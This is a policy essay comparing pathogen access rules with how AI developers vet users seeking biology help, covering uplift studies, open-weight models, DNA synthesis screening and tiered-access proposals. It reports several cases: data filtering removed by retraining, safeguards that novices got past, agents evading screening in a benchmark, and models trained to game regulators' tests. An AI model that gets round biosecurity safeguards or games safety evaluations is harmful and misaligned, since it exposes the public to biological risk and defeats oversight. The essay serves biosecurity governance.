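Unlike the select agent rules, OpenAI's main programmes leave most decisions about individuals to their employers. OpenAI therefore avoids having to judge thousands of strangers, and an employer who has worked with someone for years may judge them better than a records search would. But the arrangement is least reliable when the employer's own oversight is weak. For example, a small company could name its founder as both the lead for insider threats and the main user, and OpenAI's contract does not rule this out.

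The penalties under these programmes are contractual. If someone lies on OpenAI's form, the company has grounds to end the agreement. Prosecutors might still bring a fraud charge, as they did against Harris, but they would have to rely on general law. A person who loses access can still apply to another developer. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about misuse with the authorities and other companies where appropriate, but the company itself decides when sharing is appropriate.

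Both companies also have a commercial interest in whom they approve. A developer loses fees if it refuses a drug company, but risks being blamed for a disaster if it approves a careless customer. Outsiders cannot easily tell which pressure is stronger. The select agent programme has a milder conflict of interest, since its two agencies regulate laboratories of their own.

Figures like those in the select agent programme's annual report would help outsiders judge the companies' programmes. OpenAI's pages on its four programmes do not give the number of applications, approvals, refusals or terminations. Anthropic announced in September that it had enrolled its first participants, but did not say how many. Outsiders therefore cannot use these sources to calculate either company's refusal rate or to see whether universities fare worse than large firms.

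OpenAI has published who may apply and what it expects of them, along with the full contract for Trusted Access for Biology Research. It has said much less about what happens after a refusal. An organisation refused GPT-Rosalind can follow the instructions in its decision notice or write to customer support. Applicants to the biodefence programme should not expect detailed feedback, because there are too many of them, but they may revise and resubmit a proposal. None of these pages describes an appeal to anyone outside the company.

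Under the select agent rules, a refused applicant has no independent appeal at first either, but can eventually go to court. If OpenAI turns down a university, a virologist there may never learn whether the problem was her research, a missing policy or a mistake on the form.

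## How help from an AI model differs from a stored pathogen

When a developer closes the account of someone it no longer trusts, that person immediately loses access to the developer's model. In that narrow sense, the third premise, that someone holds the dangerous thing and can withhold it, is as true of a hosted model as of a pathogen in a locked freezer. But the developer cannot take back information the person has already obtained from the model, and it cannot control what they get from other models. The fourth premise, that people who are refused cannot easily get the thing elsewhere, is therefore much harder to defend for AI.

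### Answers that outlive the account

A laboratory that gives up a select agent must account for its stock, but a user who loses access to a model can keep the answers already received. The user can save, print or share them, and every copy is as good as the original. If a developer discovers in March that it wrongly approved someone in January, that person may still have two months of answers after the developer closes the account.

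This contrast slightly overstates how well a locked freezer contains a pathogen, because a thief who takes a trace of a culture can grow more and share it. But growing a pathogen takes equipment and some skill, and the thief may fall ill, while copying text from a model takes a few seconds.

A stronger defence of closing accounts is that much of a model's help comes through conversation, and a saved answer cannot respond to new problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which beginners with access to AI models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, which comes to about 900 each over the trial's 39 sessions. The defence works better for troubleshooting than for instructions, because the same beginners readily obtained step-by-step directions for growing cells, which would have been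 just as useful on paper after the account closed.

### Other models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody holds the model in the sense the third premise requires. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone can run the model on their own computers without an account or usage logs. They can also alter it to refuse fewer requests.

Many specialised tools are already in this position. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers apparently had not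 been holding back the riskier ones. However, a potentially dangerous tool isn't necessarily much use to a beginner, since many are designed for people who can program and already understand the biology.

For all but ten of the 398 restricted prompts in the BioTIER tests, a user refused by one general model could probably have got some kind of answer from another. The other model might come from a foreign company with no duties under American law. DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused least often, is a Chinese open-weight model.

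A model that agrees to help may still give bad advice, and BioTIER did not check whether the answers were right. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Anthropic's own tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities available nowhere else. If so, someone Anthropic turned away could not find an equal substitute. Restricting access to a leading model therefore delays an attacker, but only until an open-weight model catches up. If the gap is a year or less, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as those the beginners used in 2025.

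The fourth premise has never held perfectly for pathogens either, because most select agents occur in nature and laboratories in other countries hold them under other rules. But an attacker who wants to collect a pathogen from nature has to find it, identify it and keep it alive, which is much harder than asking another AI model for a second opinion.

Developers can also try to make an open model safer before release by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion units of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect people. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later got round this safeguard by training the model further. Their version had a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering data is not enough on its own.

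That conclusion is fair, but the filtering had some value. The second team needed data, computing power and expertise to undo it, and got only modest results on the one ability reported. Filtering probably works better against a novice than against a trained biologist who can program. Its greater weakness is that nobody can repair it after release. When someone finds a way around the safeguards on a hosted model, the developer can change the model for every user, but people who have downloaded Evo 2 keep the version they have.

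### What studies of novices have found

Withholding AI help from someone is useful only to the extent that the help would have made them more capable. Early tests, which assessed only what people could write down, found little effect. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which the model GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. In an exercise at the research organisation RAND, attack plans written with AI help were not more viable, by a statistically significant margin, than plans written without it.

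Two later studies used models from 2025 and reached very different results. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in a real laboratory for the research organisation Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, which was done entirely on computers, mainly by the company Scale AI and by SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER.

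| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 10 people without a scientific background; 47 with one who could program |
| Comparison | Random assignment to the internet alone, or the internet plus AI | The 10 alternated between working with and without AI; each of the 47 did one or the other |
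| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
| AI models | Leading models from three companies, without the filters that block dangerous requests | Several leading models, with their safeguards |
| Main result | 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6 per cent without | Answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

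Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the laboratory trial as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Its three core tasks together stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training, a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They could not ask anyone for help and had to choose their materials from a spreadsheet that included irrelevant ones.

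Only nine people finished the core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. With so few finishers, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

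More members of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

One explanation for the poor result of 2025 is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire by doing it and that a chatbot cannot put into words. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the participants' conversations by analysts from SecureBio and RAND, found that the models also frequently gave wrong advice. It reports that models from 2026 advise more accurately, so the 2025 result may be a poor guide to how beginners would do with current models.

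*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio and argues that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills, so a lack of experience is a poor safeguard. This may be right, but experienced scientists can forget how hard the basics were to learn. In the Active Site trial, 94 per cent of participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. A determined attacker could take longer, though, and would have a stronger motive than a student volunteer.

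In the computer-based study, AI helped novices far more. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had experts' scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best from them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

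Zhang and colleagues had a small sample, and their participants knew whether they were using AI. A few found some of the test questions posted online, and some, unlike most novices, had experience testing language models. None of this seems likely to explain a fourfold difference. But the ratio compares correct answers to difficult questions, most of which the unaided novices got wrong, and someone who answers correctly still has much to do before an experiment works.

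Chan and colleagues suggest that people with university training in biology may gain more from AI help than beginners do, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. If so, vetting has a weakness, because the people best able to use the help are also the most likely to have the degree, employer and publications that a developer looks for.

### Essential to an attack, or merely useful

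Refusing someone a pathogen they cannot get elsewhere stops them from releasing it, but a person refused AI help may still succeed without it, so the refusal only lowers their chance of success. In the Active Site trial, five of the nine people who finished the core tasks had used no AI.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the number of times by which AI help multiplies an attacker's chance of success, and *d* the share of attackers whom a gate deprives of that help, counting only those who find nothing as good elsewhere. Without the gate, every attacker has the higher chance. With it, the share *d* fall back to the lower one. The gate then reduces the expected number of successful attacks by:

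*d*(1 − 1/*r*)

A perfect gate prevents only about 30 per cent of successes if *r* is 1.4, roughly the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, and about 62 per cent if *r* is 2.6, the top of the range. If half the people it refuses find an equally good model elsewhere, those figures halve. For a pathogen with no other source, *r* is effectively infinite, and the gate prevents every attack by the people it refuses.

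These numbers are only an illustration, because students doing laboratory exercises are not attackers. The calculation also leaves out people who would never have tried without a capable adviser, so it understates the benefit of a gate that would discourage them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a related estimate by professional forecasters. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. On that estimate, removing AI help completely would at most halve the likelihood. The forecasters presumably expected much of the danger to come from accidents or from people who need no help. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so their agreement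 is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

Vetting access to AI help with biology can be worthwhile even if people could cause an outbreak without that help. If an outbreak could kill millions of people, reducing its likelihood by 30 per cent would justify a good deal of inconvenience. But a government or company that uses the select agent rules as a precedent should expect less benefit for the same effort than those rules provide.

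### How many people, and which ones

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held approval to handle select agents. The United States alone employs several hundred thousand life scientists, and AI models have something like a billion users. If developers vetted 300,000 biologists, they would cover about 34 times as many people as the select agent programme and run more than three times as many checks as the FBI completed for that programme between April 2003 and July 2024.

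Developers need to vet only the people who want help with restricted subjects, just as the FBI does not vet everyone who works in a hospital. The narrower those subjects are, the fewer people must apply. Software can also compare a face with a passport far faster than an analyst can read a file. Scale is therefore a manageable problem for checks of identity and employment, but a serious one for judgements about intentions, because false alarms increase in proportion to the number of people screened and someone has to investigate them.

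Even a perfect check establishes only who applied for access. Laboratory colleagues know one another by sight, but a developer sees only an account, whose owner may lend the password to a student, sell it or have it stolen. The Congressional Research Service notes that some users evaded Anthropic's regional blocks, so Anthropic was evidently mistaken about where they were.

Laboratories have a similar problem, since a technician can lend her entry card. Developers can make lending an account harder by requiring a physical security key or by checking whether one account is being used in two countries at once. They can also hold the approved person responsible for whatever anyone does with her account, much as OpenAI holds organisations responsible for their users. This gives her a good reason to guard the account, but it does little to stop a thief who is more skilled than she is.

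AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf, raise a harder problem. Chan and colleagues describe agents that divide a research goal into stages and call on other software to complete them. An approved biologist may set the goal in the evening and never read most of the requests her agent sends overnight. One agent may also serve a whole team, including people nobody has vetted. The software around the model can also enable assistance that the model alone would refuse.

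When a biologist's AI agent sends the requests, it is not obvious who counts as the vetted person. The company that built the agent knows how it works but not what the biologist wants, and her employer may not know that the agent exists. The most workable choice is probably the person who starts the agent. That person would be responsible for it, as an approved scientist is for an unapproved visitor they escort. But an escort has to stay with the visitor throughout, and nobody can watch thousands of requests as they happen. A developer would have to review the agent's whole sequence of work, since each request might look harmless alone.

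### What a hosted model makes easier

In some ways a developer can control access better than any laboratory can. A developer can record every request and answer, while a registered laboratory's inventory shows when someone took out a vial but not everything she did with its contents. Because Active Site kept its participants' conversations, Rodriguez and colleagues could still examine the advice participants had received when more than a year had passed since the trial ended.

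Logs are useful only if the developer keeps them and somebody reads them. In the anthrax case, investigators took years to focus on Bruce Ivins. Logs kept for 30 days, Anthropic's default for Mythos users, would have been deleted by then. Keeping logs longer would help such an investigation, but it would also expose the unpublished work of drug companies and universities to possible theft from the developer's computers for longer.

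A developer can also make permission very narrow. Its model could answer a vaccine team's detailed questions about the virus the team studies but still refuse questions about other viruses. Laboratory registrations are narrow too, but officials must approve an amendment before the work changes, whereas a developer can change a setting within minutes. Narrow permission is less precise than it seems, because laboratory skills carry over from one virus to another and filters sometimes misjudge requests, but it still limits what a thief gains from a stolen account.

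Access to an AI model is also simpler to end. When the government suspends a laboratory's registration, the pathogens are still in the building and someone has to guard them. A developer that closes an account has no materials to collect, and it can reopen the account the same day if it made a mistake. The developer can therefore reasonably act on weaker suspicion than would justify closing a laboratory, provided it reviews complaints quickly.

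### DNA orders as a physical checkpoint

None of these advantages applies to an open-weight model. But no model's output can infect anyone by itself. A person who has a genetic design and no sample of the organism must turn the design into physical DNA, commonly by ordering it from a supplier. With synthesis screening, the supplier can examine the order and refuse to fill it without knowing whether the customer used a hosted model, an open-weight one or none.

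On 5 November 2026 the White House released its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Nucleic acids are DNA and the related molecule RNA. The policy replaces a framework from 2024, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that it relies less on suppliers vouching for themselves and more on outside verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main duties in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

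- **Customers** who receive federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.
- **Suppliers** must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and keep their records for eight years or more.
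- **Makers of benchtop synthesisers** must build machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks to test screeners and suppliers. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will keep a public list of approved suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

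An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university therefore has a strong reason to supervise what its scientists buy. AI developers try to create this kind of supervision on the user's side by contract. The Congressional Research Service points out that the policy puts its duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers.

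Specialists have mostly welcomed the policy but point to gaps. 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make DNA harder to misuse, but notes that it covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace them but does not require it. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

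The funding gap is the most serious of these. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy would not have applied to the Canadian horsepox project, for example, because a drug company funded it. Two bipartisan bills, one in the House and one in the Senate, could extend screening to the whole American market, and NTI wants Congress to combine them. Until it does, a future president can revise the policy, and NIST must do its share only if it has the money. Endy says that funding is still uncertain.

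Foreign suppliers are outside the policy unless they want customers with American grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this incentive could spread screening abroad without a treaty, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio proposes goals for judging progress. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, which is the fifth premise applied to synthesis.

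AI can also weaken synthesis screening, since the software may miss an AI-designed sequence that has the same function as a known dangerous one but looks different. Chan and colleagues report a benchmark in which every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert at laboratory design tasks, including one on evading this screening. NTI therefore wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

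Vetting for AI help and screening of DNA synthesis orders can support each other. If vetting stopped 60 per cent of attackers and screening independently stopped 60 per cent of the rest, together they would stop 84 per cent. They would not be fully independent, because a good enough AI model could also help someone get past the DNA supplier's checks. Developers therefore have a strong reason to refuse questions about evading those checks, even from most approved scientists. Neither measure would stop an insider who already had the training and the pathogen, as the Justice Department believed Ivins did.

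## Proposals for vetting users of AI in biology

Few developers of biological AI tools appear to vet their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of them. Marshall and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that companies in related fields already check whether a customer belongs to a suitable institution, but that nobody had done this systematically for AI and biosecurity. Several authors have proposed ways for developers to do it. Some would check users of riskier tools more strictly, some would have universities and companies vouch for their own scientists, and some would restrict the data that models learn from.

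### Stricter checks for riskier tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. The level depends mainly on how much a tool could help someone do harm. It may rise if the tool was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. What users must prove depends on the level and on whether they download the tool or use it on the developer's computers.

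| Risk level | Example | Who may use a hosted tool | Who may download the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many proteins or genomes, not yet tested in a laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy that avoid patients' existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
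| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool |

Hosting lowers the requirement by one level, so a hosted level 4 tool has the same entry conditions as a downloaded level 3 tool. Carter and Butchello justify this by noting that a host can watch for unusual patterns of use, keep safeguards in place and refuse requests, whereas someone who downloads the whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

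The checks build on one another:

1. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a tie to an institution or group with a plausible interest in such tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can establish the tie.
2. To show a reason to use the tool, the user gives firmer proof of identity, such as a video call or a government identity document. The developer also looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer whose mission fits.
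3. To show a specific project, the user supplies documents such as a grant award or evidence of institutional oversight. The developer may also contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those of DNA suppliers, but the logic of the checks partly resembles that of the select agent rules, which require a laboratory to show that a person has a legitimate need and to describe the work before it starts. The checks are considerably lighter than those rules, however, and do not include a search of criminal records. Even at level 4, users prove less than customers who order risky DNA sequences, because suppliers often ask those customers for a biosafety officer's signed approval. One justification for the lighter checks is that these tools produce designs, not physical material.

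A more serious difference is that developers grade their own tools. A laboratory cannot decide that a listed pathogen is safe to ignore, but a developer who wants to publish a tool openly has a reason to put it in level 1. Developers and funders told Carter and Butchello in interviews that they had often judged risk case by case, with little guidance. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, argues that until security experts specify the threats, nobody can say which tools need managed access, who should manage it or who should be given it.

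The government could set the levels instead. In written testimony to a House committee, Pannu (2025), a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, recommended that Congress authorise the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define the narrow group of biological models that pose risks to society. This would give AI tools an official boundary much like the select agent list, with the same problem of keeping it up to date.

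Academic developers may have little reason to adopt these proposals. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that the committees took years to start rewarding open-source software. Most would still give no credit for a tool released only to approved users, and the developer would have to pay to host it every year. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which would address the cost but not the lack of credit toward promotion.

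### Institutions that vouch for their scientists

Software cannot yet reliably tell whether a newly designed protein or genome would be dangerous. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes that developers give more weight to who is asking. Its three-stage proposal borrows from banking, where the law requires banks to verify each customer's identity and then monitor their transactions for signs of crime.

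1. A scientist applies through her employer, which confirms her identity and vouches for her plans. The developer decides which institutions to trust, and sets a higher standard for riskier tools.
2. Software compares what the tool produces with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a result looks worrying and the scientist's stated purpose does not explain it, the developer can hold it back while a person reviews it.
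3. The developer watches each account over time for behaviour that does not fit the stated purpose. A person must review the evidence before the developer suspends anyone.

This scheme relies heavily on the user's stated purpose, which a reviewer compares with the sequences the user produces. A researcher developing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer would let her continue. The reviewer would look more closely at the same sequences from someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The comparison is useful only if the stated purpose is specific, since "vaccine research" could explain almost anything.

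Developers would also refuse anyone on the government's lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and foreign organisations under export restrictions, and anyone convicted under the biological weapons laws. These grounds are much narrower than the nine that bar a person from select agents, so a conviction for tax fraud, for example, would not disqualify anyone.

Feldman and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent for dividing the work. Under that program, the government sets the rules and registered laboratories control day-to-day access, so officials do not have to manage thousands of scientists directly.

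The select agent rules are a precedent for less delegation than Feldman and colleagues propose. Under these rules, the government must still approve each person and inspect each laboratory. In the basic version of the banking scheme, an institution can vouch for anyone who is not on an exclusion list, and no inspector checks how carefully it does so.

For the riskiest models, Feldman and colleagues offer an option closer to the select agent rules. A federal body, perhaps within the Department of Energy or the CDC, would vet individual researchers and keep a register of high-risk models. Research institutions could still make the first assessment, which the government would review, and developers would keep monitoring use. They consider this the most rigorous option and probably the hardest to carry out, because it needs dedicated money and staff. They do not specify which records the federal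 body would search. As a less ambitious step, federal agencies could make research grants conditional on institutions vetting their own users of these tools.

The comparison with banking best supports the fifth premise, that legitimate users can bear the burden of vetting. Feldman and colleagues point out that banks check every customer and payment systems still handle enormous volumes, so identity checks need not stop legitimate work. The comparison is weaker evidence for the second premise, that a gatekeeper can recognise the people to refuse, because banks can learn what crime looks like from a very large number of suspicious transactions, while AI developers have hardly any known cases of a user planning a biological attack.

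### Restricting the data that models learn from

Anyone with enough computing power can train a biological model, but the laboratory measurements that make it good at predicting how a virus will behave are expensive to produce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting access to the most worrying new data. It sorts data into five biosecurity data levels, which resemble laboratory biosafety levels only in name.

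| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as which species a virus infects, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
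| 3 | Traits such as how easily a virus spreads, for families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than known natural ones, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Medical researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records, though not for training large AI models. A researcher who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take the model out of the environment.

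There is some evidence that withholding data works. Leaving out viral data made both Evo 2 and the protein-design model ESM3 worse at tasks involving viruses. But Chan and colleagues report that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts, even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences from its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if models can learn dangerous traits from ordinary sequence data alone, as a few already seem to do.

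The restrictions would also not cover data that is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that less scrupulous people could use data that stays on the web to retrain a model. Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access", but nobody should post such data where anonymous users can download it. If the controls on new data worked, they would reduce the danger of open-weight models, which vetting users cannot do.

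Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal involves more legislation than the other two. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear rules for all scientists, including those without federal money. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. They drew these principles from decades of American research oversight. The select agent rules already apply to privately funded laboratories and rest on a clear list. The rules do less well on independence and speed, because the agencies in charge regulate their own laboratories and some applicants have waited years.

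One objection to the scheme is that it could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a later post by the same writer as *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, considers how the scheme would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues say policymakers should lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That answers much of the objection, but someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and the data are most useful before everybody agrees that it is. An automatic trigger, such as a declaration by the World Health Organization, would be quicker than a committee, though it could still come weeks after scientists needed the data.

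### Licensing developers, and bills in Congress

Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the select agent rules for lessons about licensing AI developers, but did not settle how a licensed developer should vet its users. They would require licences only for the riskiest models, to avoid stifling research or entrenching the largest companies. They think well-trained government inspectors with regular outside advice could oversee developers, as they do laboratories, but expect an AI regulator to struggle to compete with private-sector salaries.

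Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw the lesson that an official checklist for testing AI models may have to stay secret, even though the select agent list has to be public. A developer that knew exactly which questions a regulator would use could train its model to pass the test without making the model any safer. For the same reason, they also want regulators to change the tests often.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also doubt that anyone can judge new dangers well enough. In 2010 the National Research Council considered whether regulators could predict how dangerous a pathogen would be from its genetic sequence, and concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation were many decades away. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that AI models may be equally hard to assess, and suggest slowing or pausing development until assessment improves. They acknowledge that some of their lessons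 are ideas that AI experts already favoured, and that the pathogen rules illustrate these ideas rather than provide the evidence for them.

Congress has considered several bills on AI and biology in 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes one on making biological data ready for AI models, one on standards and evaluation tools for AI, and one that could have the next biodefence assessment examine engineered biology. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in January, comes closer to vetting people. But ARI, an advocacy group that welcomed the bill, describes its safeguards as applying to laboratories that make DNA, so any customer checks would apply to people who order DNA, not people who use AI.

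According to these summaries, none of the four bills would create vetting of individual AI users. The Congressional Research Service gives only examples, so another bill might. Bills the present Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

### One applicant under three designs

A hypothetical virologist develops vaccines at an institute with 11 staff, in a country that issues no clearances for work with pathogens. She has a doctorate, six publications and a small grant from a foreign charity. She wants to use a hosted American tool that predicts how well a vaccine would protect people against new variants of a virus. The tool's developer has put it in level 4.

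| | Accept existing pathogen clearances | Rely on a trusted institution | Create a government clearance for AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government that issued the clearance | Her institute vouches for her; the developer decides whether to trust the institute | A new or existing federal body, perhaps after her institute's assessment |
| What they check | Mainly criminal, immigration and security records | Her job, her project and government exclusion lists | Probably records, foreign ties and her need for the tool |
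| Where she gets stuck | Nobody in her country can issue a clearance | The developer has never heard of her institute | The American government may have no records about her, or may not accept applicants abroad |
| Possible way round | Move to a laboratory abroad that can put her forward | Find a larger institution to sponsor her | Submit police certificates and references from home |

American and Canadian officials consider only people whom an approved laboratory puts forward. If an AI developer accepts only existing clearances, a researcher overseas with no such laboratory to nominate her will be rejected before anyone looks at her record. A fellowship abroad might qualify her, but moving to another continent is a lot to require for access to an online AI service.

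She has a better chance if vetting relies on institutions, though how much better depends on what evidence the developer wants. Feldman and colleagues suggest that developers might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research or an existing relationship, and her institute has none of these. Under Carter and Butchello's checks for a hosted level 4 tool, she could supply her institute's web page, her passport and her list of publications in an afternoon. If her internet connection were too unreliable for a hosted tool, she would need to download it, and the charity's grant letter would be a good start on the extra paperwork.

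The easier route is vulnerable to impostors, who could produce much of the same evidence. A website and an email address cost very little, and a patient attacker could acquire a few publications. The more readily a developer accepts small institutes it does not know, the easier it becomes to invent one. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced government could set up a front institution.

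Sponsorship would let her rely on a larger university's reputation, but the university would first have to decide whether to sponsor her. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how even a university's own staff can be left waiting for a decision. Lavinda, a chemist, had obtained a free 25-seat AI workspace for her research team. Her American university's policy required a review even of free tools, so she asked its IT service whether the team could use the workspace for public scientific data. She received a ticket number, but when she stopped tracking the request 18 days later, nobody had answered the question or told her who would.

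That was one request at one university, and 18 days is not a very long wait for a committee. But Lavinda also examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI, and the public terms of eight or nine did not make clear that a successful applicant could start work without further action by her institution. Her team wanted to use only unrestricted information. A university would presumably take longer to decide whether to take responsibility for a foreign virologist it does not employ.

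A government clearance could be the fairest of the three if the body in charge accepted applicants from anywhere and judged them on their own records, but it could also be the worst for her. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether people abroad could apply. In *The Uncleared Lab*, the blogger aghuff proposes deeper and continuing investigation of the people who operate the most capable biological design tools, as a condition of federal funding or of running the highest-containment laboratories. She has neither the funding nor such a laboratory, so she would have no clearance to apply for. If the developer still required the clearance from every user, she would be shut out.

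### Researchers outside established institutions

A retired scientist, a founder between companies or a self-taught programmer who writes useful biology software may have no employer or anyone else to vouch for them. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that common measures of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions, especially over researchers in poorer countries. Lavinda found that five of the ten academic programmes she examined admitted only certain types of institution. The Cotton and Klobuchar bill would also favour established institutions by giving accredited universities faster reviews, according to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation.

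Carter and Butchello reply that developers should apply their criteria flexibly. One of their interviewees wanted a person as well as software to judge unusual applications, and another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. They also argue that open release is less fair than it sounds, because a small institute may be free to download a model but lack the computers or programmers to run it. A hosted tool with a simple website could reach more people even with some checks, which is a good argument for the virologist if she passes them.

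Feldman and colleagues are stricter. They see little reason for a person who has no institution and isn't doing advanced research to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. They argue that most designs need laboratory testing before they are useful, and that laboratory work already requires an employer or a partner. Anyone else can look for a sponsor. But they would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a possible sign of risk. A university may refuse for reasons unrelated to whether the applicant is dangerous, for example because its lawyers are busy or because she writes in a language nobody there reads.

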